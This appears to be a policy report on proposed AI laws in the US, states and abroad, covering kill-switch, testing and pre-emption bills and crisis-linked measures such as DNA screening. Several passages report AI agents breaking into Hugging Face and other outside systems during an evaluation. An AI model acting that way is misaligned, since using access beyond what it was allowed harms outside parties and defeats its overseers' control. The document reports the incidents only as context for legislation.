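Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require every developer of an advanced system to take part. The department could demand the system's code, training data and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent form of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

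The bill gives the department no power to stop a dangerous model, so a developer that handed over everything and failed every test could still release its system. A commentator in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) still considers the bill regulation in practice because of its fines, and expects it to grow into active oversight.

The bill is short enough to fit into a larger one, but its ban and its programme don't start or end together. The ban on releasing systems outside the programme has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, while the department would have 90 days to create the programme. A developer that released a model in the meantime would break the ban with no programme to join. The sunset clause has a similar flaw, because it ends the programme but not the ban. Courts would probably avoid such absurd readings, but a developer's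 lawyers could still cite these flaws in a dispute.

The bill's definitions would also cause trouble. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the department could change this definition only if Congress passed a resolution approving the change. By contrast, the 2002 pathogen law lets agencies update their list themselves. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so read literally it covers a chatbot that writes five paragraphs when asked for three.

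The bill includes no funding, right of appeal or clause on state laws. It also doesn't specify how the department would protect the weights it collected, even though anyone who stole them could run the model.

### Bills to shut models down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is a more complete text. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models and cut off users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, up to a full shutdown.

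The bill settles many details that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill leaves open. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would administer it and update the definitions every year without a vote in Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the government did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day.

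The draft is stamped 13 July 2026, and Lieu and Moran introduced the bill ten days later, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that week, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. So the sponsors seem to have had most of the text ready before the public learned of the incident that made the bill newsworthy.

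The bill might not have covered that incident, though. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", and the agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The government could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the agents are inside another company's systems. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a developer that kept its best model for internal use could escape the rules for that model.

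The Lieu-Moran bill also provides no money and does not settle how it would affect state AI laws. It gives the cybersecurity agency 90 days to write the rules and includes no fallback that takes effect if the agency is late. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule on reporting cyberattacks.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a much narrower version, in which companies, not the government, would control the shutdown switch. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that he planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He thought it was the only AI bill that could pass soon. A switch that only the company controls would help if the company wanted to stop a malfunction, but would help less if the company and the government disagreed about the danger.

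### A ban and a head start

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence outright, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. In December 2025, Sanders had also called for a national pause on building data centres. The ban is easy to explain in a crisis but very hard to draft, because it has to stop a system before anyone builds it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of superintelligence includes matching human performance in most domains and potentially modifying itself in ways that escape control. An inspector could apply this definition to a finished system, but a ban would need something measurable in advance, such as a limit on compute.

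Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the first chip subsidy bill, introduced a package of AI bills in July 2026. One, the Secure AI Development Act, would require companies to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The agency could test the model but not block it or order changes. An executive order already lets companies voluntarily offer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Because Warner's bill makes a small change to an existing arrangement and relies on an existing agency, it is one of the easiest of these proposals to attach to a defence bill. It also includes a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, among other provisions (Sen. Warner's office, 2026).

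### State laws as models

California and New York have the only American laws specific to frontier developers that a drafter could copy with some confidence that they work as law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties, including publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. All covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

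New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It sets up an office in the state's financial regulator and allows a fine of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The act's main duties begin in January 2027.

Neither law lets the state order a model off the market. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI point out that the laws mostly require documents similar to those the leading companies already published voluntarily. This makes the laws easy to follow and copy, but it also limits what they can prevent. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on catastrophic risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on general law.

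In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concludes that the draft's rules on safety plans closely track the state laws, and that its transparency reports largely match them. The draft adds licensed outside auditors, whom the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would approve. CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, exists by the Commerce Secretary's decision. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would establish CAISI in statute and set a fine of $1 million for each violation.

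Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that industry critics objected to the audits and data sharing, while a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By 22 July the sponsors had a bill text, the *Frontier Act* (2026). It sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same as SB 53.

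OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) in the same week as the June draft. It is a policy paper that somebody would still have to turn into a bill. The company's summary, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), lists three parts: a national framework based on the state laws, a stronger CAISI and a wider government effort to prepare for AI threats. OpenAI calls the first part "reverse federalism" because the states would agree on rules that Congress would later adopt. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the paper, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the state laws include Illinois's SB 315 as well as the California and New York laws.

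In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, added some details in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reports, but only for the few best-funded laboratories. He also wrote that OpenAI was still working out which incidents a federal rule should cover. That definition is the most important one in an incident-reporting law, and OpenAI had more recent experience of such incidents than almost anyone. OpenAI has an obvious interest in one national rule that it helped to write, but its public support for mandatory rules removes what is usually the first objection, that the industry could not live with them.

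### Pre-emption and the bills that carried it

The most persistent attempts to use a must-pass bill since 2025 have been attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

| Date | Vehicle | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Budget bill | Bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Annual defence bill | Bar enforcement of state AI laws | Congress left it out |
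| December 2025 | Executive order | Tell the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and threaten some federal broadband money | President Trump signed it |
| June 2026 | Obernolte-Trahan draft | Pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, with federal duties in their place | No floor vote |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Override state laws, with a duty of care and a federal power to block models | Talks stalled |

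The 2025 moratorium had a ready text, White House support and a place in a bill that leaders were determined to pass. The bill got the moratorium to a vote, but the moratorium lost almost unanimously because governors and state legislators of both parties objected, as did children's safety campaigners. Republicans tried again within months, as *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that November.

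The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that the executive order that followed worried state officials, especially in California, which has enacted more AI rules than any other state. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on lawsuits and federal money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since that December. Winter and Bullock add that an agency could override conflicting state rules if Congress first authorised it to regulate AI.

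The 2026 drafts offer the states' defenders something in return for pre-emption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined pre-emption with stronger powers than either state law contains. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would also extend an expiring law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal 2035, according to *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026), which would have given members who cared only about cybersecurity a reason to vote for it.

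As with the surveillance bargains of 2001, the risk with these packages is that Congress, in a hurry, could pass the pre-emption and drop the duties. Winter and Bullock argue that federal rules should come first, or in the same bill, because Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023) and would be unlikely to fill the gap later. A drafter could make the pre-emption clause take effect only when the federal duties do, and only for state laws on the same subject. Supporters of pre-emption could likewise make the federal duties take effect only when pre-emption does, so that they never come on top of 50 sets of state duties.

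### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock think governments should mostly avoid strict AI rules for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate later, an approach they call radical optionality. They argue that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and that it is very uncertain what such AI could do. If it has military uses, governments will eventually regulate it. Hiring experts and building secure ways to handle company secrets takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late and probably regulate badly.

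They want developers to report to government and publish safety information, and they want whistleblowers protected. They want government to test models more, and they also want it to pay more to attract experts and to create a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. They are much less concerned about public spending than about slowing innovation. They argue that a measure would be worthwhile even if it had only a 5% chance of improving the outcome.

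Their best evidence concerns definitions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold quickly, while legislators would have had to pass a new law. The Lieu-Moran bill uses the same $100 million threshold but would update it every year, which would limit how outdated it could become.

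The essay, published in April 2026, presents its proposals as politically realistic, but that argument is weaker now. It gave a pause on data centre construction as an example of a policy with no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and New York adopted one within months.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out new emergency powers because they fear that a government could use them to punish its opponents or entrench itself. They cite the US Department of War's threats against Anthropic during a contract dispute. But an expert agency with good information and no authority could only advise during a crisis, and someone would have to write the missing powers in a hurry. The Lieu-Moran bill would allow orders only in defined incidents, require a report to Congress and permit an appeal. Legislators drafting a bill in a week would probably not write safeguards as good as these.

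Their measures suit crises that have little to do with AI, because money and hiring powers fit easily into relief and defence bills and rarely provoke rich opponents. But a later government can cut staff just as easily, as one did at the Office of Financial Research, and no statute yet protects CAISI.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, urges Congress to start with a commission of legislators, former officials, company representatives and independent experts. It would publish a first report within six months and consider the government's role, developers' responsibilities, information sharing and agreements with other countries, including China. Baird models the proposal on the response to the September 2001 attacks, when a private task force drafted an intelligence-sharing plan that the official 9/11 Commission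 later incorporated.

A commission is easy to create in a crisis because it commits nobody to anything, but leaders could use one to delay a decision for the same reason. Baird has published an article, not a bill, and it does not cover who would appoint the members, who would pay for the work or whether the members could demand company records. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission would be a better model than the 9/11 Commission on one point, because it published draft laws along with its advice.

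### Treaties and emergency powers outside the United States

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a finished treaty. It protects human rights and democracy, gives countries much freedom in how they apply it to companies, and sets no limits on frontier AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published the most detailed draft treaty on the subject in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and monitored smaller ones. Owners of more than a small number of advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft has articles on inspection, research restrictions and withdrawal, so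 diplomats would have a text to work from. But no government has agreed to its core, so it fails the first condition that the Chatham House paper sets for an off-the-shelf agreement. It also depends on a new international body, and the existing agencies that could do the work, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, have no mandate for chips.

The EU already has something closer to an emergency power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The process was not designed to work quickly, and it depends on risks from the model itself, so a blackout or a war would not by itself give the Commission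 new authority over AI companies.

The Act also has an emergency exemption. National authorities may let someone use a high-risk AI system before it has completed the required checks, for reasons such as public security or protecting life and health. In urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies can use the system first and apply for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. The exemption is well drafted, but the EU has postponed the checks it relaxes until at least December 2027.

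Britain has no general AI law, so in a crisis ministers would probably turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make emergency regulations on almost any subject if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations must be proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use the act even during COVID-19, preferring public health law and a new statute. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, included a narrower power to direct companies, including data centre operators, on national security grounds. A British drafter could prepare model regulations under the 2004 act now.

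### Grading the proposals

The table applies the drafting checklist to the proposals with enough public detail to judge. "Yes" means that the text settles the point, even if it does so badly. A dash means that public summaries leave the point open. The table omits the Kennedy, Sanders and Warner bills because accounts of them mostly describe only one main rule in each.

| Proposal | Definitions | Powers | Agency | Money | Access to data | Enforcement | Dates | Other laws |
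|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Lieu-Moran shutdown bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| Baird's commission | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Not needed | Partly | Not needed |
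| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Partly | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |

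Funding is the most common gap. Neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor the Lieu-Moran bill provides any, so the Department of Energy, for example, would have to pay for testing with money meant for other work. Sponsors often leave funding out on purpose, because a bill without a cost is easier to introduce and another committee controls spending. In a crisis, the omission matters less if the proposal is attached to a spending bill, but someone still has to know how much to ask for.

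Many of the drafts also do not specify what happens if an agency misses its deadline or how it should protect the secrets it collects. The Hawley-Blumenthal and Lieu-Moran bills do not address state AI laws, perhaps because any clause on the subject would start the fight over pre-emption. The omission only postpones that fight until a negotiator raises the subject.

A ban on state AI laws needs far less drafting than a testing programme, because courts would enforce it and no agency would have to run it. Supporters of looser rules therefore have an advantage when time is short. Supporters of tighter rules can reduce that advantage by preparing a narrow requirement that an existing agency could administer, such as incident reporting modelled on California's.

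### Why the alarm of September 2026 led to no vote

The summer's AI incidents gave Congress an unusually direct reason to act. In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. Hawley and Blumenthal, whose bill text had been public for almost a year, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on it and cited the agents that had broken into outside systems.

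House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess ending after the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Members were divided within each party (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*). When the Associated Press canvassed Congress, Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other unfinished work, including the budget, and doubted that anyone would get to AI.

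Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that a Senate proposal from Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune looked like the only viable option before 2027. Thune largely controlled what reached the floor, but the three had not published or agreed on a text. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

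No leader was willing to schedule Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, and the negotiators, who did have a leader, had not agreed on a text. Neither problem was easy to fix in three weeks. Unanimous consent, the quicker route, failed too. Around the end of the month a Republican senator blocked Warner's AI safety bill, though the Senate passed Warner's bills on health care cybersecurity and the tax agency's customer service, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley announced another bill, on companies' liability for attacks by their AI agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

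The episode suggests that a good draft is not enough. The proposals clearly addressed the problem, the leading companies wanted rules, and the sponsors came from both parties. An AI proposal tied to a flood or a bank failure would have a much weaker link to the problem. But the alarm over AI did not create a bill that leaders had to pass. A war or a pandemic usually does, and an AI clause could be added to that bill without needing its own place on the calendar. Solender notes that crises are now the most common occasions for major bipartisan laws, citing the infrastructure, chip and gun laws of 2021 and 2022.

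Congress still had to fund the government and pass the defence bill in the autumn, and either bill could have carried an AI proposal. The obstacle was getting the text included. Party leaders and a few committee chairs decide what goes into those bills, so a sponsor who has finished drafting should next find out which of them, and which of their staff, would accept the text. These decision-makers will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, as *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes. Cruz will lose his committee chair and Johnson the speakership, but Trump will keep his veto.

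## Matching AI proposals to kinds of crisis

Officials in a crisis will look at an AI proposal if it helps answer one of their urgent questions. After a blackout, for example, they want to know which large users of electricity they can cut off, so a register of data centres would help and a licence for frontier AI would not. For each of six kinds of crisis, the table lists the AI measures that come closest to helping and laws that those measures could amend. It is mostly American because most pending drafts are.

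| Crisis | What officials need | AI measures | Law or rule to amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | A way to make the next outbreak less likely | Screening of gene-synthesis orders, testing of AI models for biological risk | The November 2026 screening policy, the 2002 pathogen law |
| Terrorist attack or war | Ways to keep dangerous technology from the enemy | Security for model weights, chip tracking, rules for military and police use | Export controls, the annual defence bill |
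| Financial crash | A list of who owes what to whom, and a decision on whom to rescue | Disclosure of AI companies' debts, identifiers, failure plans, rescue conditions | Dodd-Frank Act, Bankruptcy Code |
| Power failure or price shock | A decision on whose supply to cut and who pays | Register of data centres, powers to curtail them, faster permits | Federal Power Act, state utility laws |
| Major cyberattack | Early news of who else the attackers hit | AI questions in incident reports, emergency contacts | The 2022 reporting law |
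| Recession | Figures on who is losing work, and why | Data on AI and jobs | Layoff notice law, labour surveys |

### Pandemics and mail-order DNA

Companies make DNA to order and ship it to customers, and someone with enough skill could assemble the pieces into a dangerous virus. Screening means the company compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Screening puts no duty on AI developers, but it belongs among AI proposals because biosecurity experts expect AI models to help people with the other steps in making a virus, which makes the purchase of DNA a more important place to stop them.

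After a pandemic, supporters of screening DNA orders could argue in one sentence that nobody should be able to order the DNA of a pandemic pathogen by post. The argument is sound even if the pandemic came from an animal, as long as they don't claim that screening would have prevented it.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order on risky research. The policy, described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through screening software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious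 orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the laboratory, must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

A private laboratory with no federal grant can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the text of S. 3741, would have the Commerce Secretary write binding rules. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, lists maximum fines of $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation. Several companies that the rules would bind, including Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, endorse the bill, according to Senator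 Tom Cotton's office. They already screen, and they compete with suppliers that save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also credits the momentum to agreement between the parties on national security, but warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator.

Fairly little drafting remains. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the bills, cover every supplier, and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, with a review every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including on dangerous sequences that AI has redesigned to look harmless. The text also needs to provide money, because NIST's duties under the current policy depend on available funds. It could usefully include targets like those in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*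 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), which calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% of suppliers to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new policy, relays the main objections. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that a terrorist could order many pieces shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. S. 3741 partly addresses this by requiring suppliers to support a system for detecting split orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can alter DNA without ordering any, that the policy leaves out machines already in laboratories, and that vaccines and hospitals need more money too. Her last point is the hardest to answer after a natural pandemic, so supporters should present screening as a cheap addition to a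 relief bill rather than as competition for its budget.

**Testing AI models for biological risk** is a weaker match, because a natural outbreak gives officials no evidence that a chatbot is dangerous and nobody has settled what a model would have to do to fail. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary, OpenAI's blueprint specifies pre-emption far more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors on which testing depends. OpenAI's plan would not let the evaluator block a release after a failed test, while a framework that Anthropic published eight days later would let the government block or reverse one. A drafter could look for wording in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report whose appendices cover legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

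Most supporters of looser AI rules seem to underestimate the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005. It lets the health secretary protect makers of medicines and medical devices from lawsuits during an emergency, and it overrides conflicting state laws. In August 2020 the health department used it to let pharmacists vaccinate children in states that did not allow this. Some AI diagnostic software counts as a medical device, so a declaration in the next pandemic could suspend parts of state AI law for those products without a vote in Congress. Patients would then bear the harm from errors. A fair draft would end the protection when the emergency ends and require hospitals to report errors.

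### War and terrorist attacks

In a war, officials worry about an enemy stealing the weights of a leading model. The US government can already restrict a model without a new law. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes how the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's models and withdrew them almost 20 days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, quickly share information about ways of getting past its safeguards, and set aside compute for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

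Supporters of better security for weights therefore need to write the accompanying standard more than a new power. The text should settle how well a developer has to protect its weights, how long it has to comply and where it can appeal. RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of protection in 2024, the highest intended to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. A clause in the defence bill could require a named level from any developer that sells to the military. The strongest objection is that the highest levels could badly slow research just when the government wants faster results.

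Chip tracking also has a drafted bill. Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to check their location before companies can export them. It amends existing export controls, and its link to a war is obvious. But Nvidia can argue that an enemy could also target any hidden control inside a chip. The same argument defeated access to encryption keys in 2001. Nvidia could add that tracking loses it customers, since China's internet regulator questioned the company about possible back doors in July 2025. A draft that only lets a chip report its location, and gives nobody a way to switch the chip off, would answer much of this.

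A war or an attack is a very bad time to propose limits on how soldiers and police use AI. The US military already has a policy, Directive 3000.09, that requires commanders to keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Congress could turn the directive into law through the defence bill, but in wartime it is more likely to be asked for an exemption. For police, the European Union's AI Act is a useful model because it includes an emergency exception written in advance. It bans live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, including a terrorist threat, and gives police 24 hours to seek approval in an urgent case. Without an exception like that, legislators may drop the whole limit after an attack.

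### A crash and a failing AI company

Axios (2025) reported that the AI industry had borrowed billions of dollars with Nvidia chips as collateral. A fall in demand for the chips would reduce the value of that collateral. If those loans set off a crash, it would not be a carrier crisis, because AI would be one of its causes. But after a crash that began in property or government debt, regulators would still ask which lenders were exposed to AI companies.

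The Office of Financial Research can demand data from financial companies, so it could already ask lenders about loans secured on chips, but it could not question the AI company that borrowed the money. Unlike listed companies, private companies generally don't have to publish their debts. A one-page provision, still to be drafted, would add large AI developers and data centre owners to the firms the office can question, with a standard form for debts, leases and long-term purchase commitments. The strongest objection is that, after its staff cuts, the office would have too few people to review the forms.

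Regulators would also want to know which banks depend on the same AI provider. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) proposes that each firm keep a register of its AI dependencies and a tested fallback for the important ones. It treats a fallback that exists only on paper as no protection, such as a bank's plan to return to human reviewers it has already dismissed. Since January 2025, the European Union has required financial firms to keep a register of technology contracts and plans for leaving them. American bank regulators could use the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine firms that provide services to banks.

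Identifiers for models and agents would help these registers, as the legal entity identifier helped after 2008. EU rules already require investment firms to name the algorithm behind a trade when they report it. Nobody has decided whether an updated model needs a new code, or whether an agent's code should belong to the company that built the model or the one that sold the agent. Such identifiers are cheap, but they would be a low priority after a crash.

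The largest gap is the lack of **a plan for failure**. The Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to write plans for their own orderly collapse, often called living wills. AI developers have no such duty, and the government's special process for winding up financial companies does not cover them, so a developer that ran out of money would go into ordinary bankruptcy. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, expects that even establishing what the company owns would be difficult, because its code and data may be mixed with parts that it licenses or that run on somebody else's equipment. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* adds that the law usually protects model weights, if at all, as trade secrets. A leak during a chaotic sale could therefore destroy most of their value.

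Bankruptcy courts try to get the most for creditors, so the weights could go to whoever paid the most. Existing rules would let the government examine a foreign buyer but not an American one with poor security. There is a precedent for a narrow fix. In 2000 a bankrupt toy retailer, Toysmart, tried to sell its customers' personal data, and in 2005 Congress provided for an independent ombudsman to advise the court on such sales. A similar clause could require the court to hear from CAISI, the government's AI testing office, before approving a sale of frontier weights. A fuller plan would also settle:

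- who keeps the models running for hospitals and other essential customers, for how long, and with whose money
- who keeps watching for misuse after the safety staff have left
- who holds the weights until a sale, and when to destroy them
- which outside suppliers, such as cloud companies, have to continue their service.

Companies could fairly object that a plan written years before a crisis will be wrong about almost everything. This is less of a problem for the list of suppliers and customers than for the plan built on it, so updating the list every year is more useful than writing a long plan.

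A proposal published in Lawfare would have frontier AI companies share liability for any harm that one of them could not pay for. This would give each company a reason to watch the others. In a crash, though, it could spread the damage, because the surviving companies would have to pay when they could least afford to.

**Conditions on a rescue** are easier to write, and Congress has written them before. In 2020 it required airlines that took pandemic aid to accept limits on layoffs, share buybacks and executive pay. For an AI company, the conditions could be independent testing before each release, incident reports, a specified level of security for its model weights, and a public share in any recovery. Their weakness is moral hazard, meaning lenders take more risk if they think the government will pay. In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, seemed to suggest a federal guarantee.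 Axios called the remark misunderstood but counted it among the reasons for talk of OpenAI being "too big to fail". Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* argues that developers who overstate how indispensable they are can turn politicians against AI policy that favours the industry. The safest draft would only set conditions for any rescue power Congress later creates, without creating one itself.

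### Blackouts and rising bills

In an emergency, a grid operator needs to know where the large users are, how much power they draw and how fast they can stop. The Texas law on emergency cut-offs covers new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more, but there is no national equivalent. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run during an emergency. Congress wrote it with suppliers in mind, so a clause covering very large customers would settle whether it applies to data centres.

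What remains to be drafted is mostly the order in which sites lose power. A data centre may handle hospital records and emergency calls while also training a new model, and its owner may be the only one who can tell these loads apart. The text should require owners to divide their load into classes in advance, with AI training cut first, since a developer can usually pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy. The strongest objection comes from security officials, who would not want a list of every site and its backup generators to leak. Keeping the list confidential would address this, but local residents who want to see it could not.

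A price shock raises a different question, who pays for new power lines, and Oregon's separate charges for data centres are the model to copy. It also creates the best opening for faster permits. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) praised the Energy Department for moving to streamline state-by-state procedures, which it called a major barrier to building energy infrastructure for AI. When bills are rising, it is easy to argue for building power plants faster but hard to argue the same for data centres. A draft true to that argument would give quicker approval only to data centres that bring their own new supply and agree to switch off on request. Supporters and opponents of data centres might both accept that bargain, but opponents should watch for a final version that keeps the faster permits and drops the switch-off requirement.

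### Cyberattacks and lost jobs

After a major cyberattack that did not involve AI, officials would still want to know whether AI companies had lost anything. The simplest measure would add two questions to the reporting form under the 2022 law on cyberattacks, asking whether the attackers reached any model weights and whether the victim suspects that they used AI. Each frontier developer would also name a contact who can be reached by phone at any hour. Neither measure needs a new agency, but the reporting rule is unfinished.

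A related law has protected companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats since 2015. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap extends it only until 11 December 2026. Banks and utilities want it extended to 2035 in the defence bill. An amendment could make clear that the protection also covers warnings about misbehaving AI agents. On 12 November a government AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The best objection to such reporting is that most victims can't tell whether an attack used AI. A water company that has lost its billing system has little idea whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code, so "unknown" has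 to be an acceptable answer.

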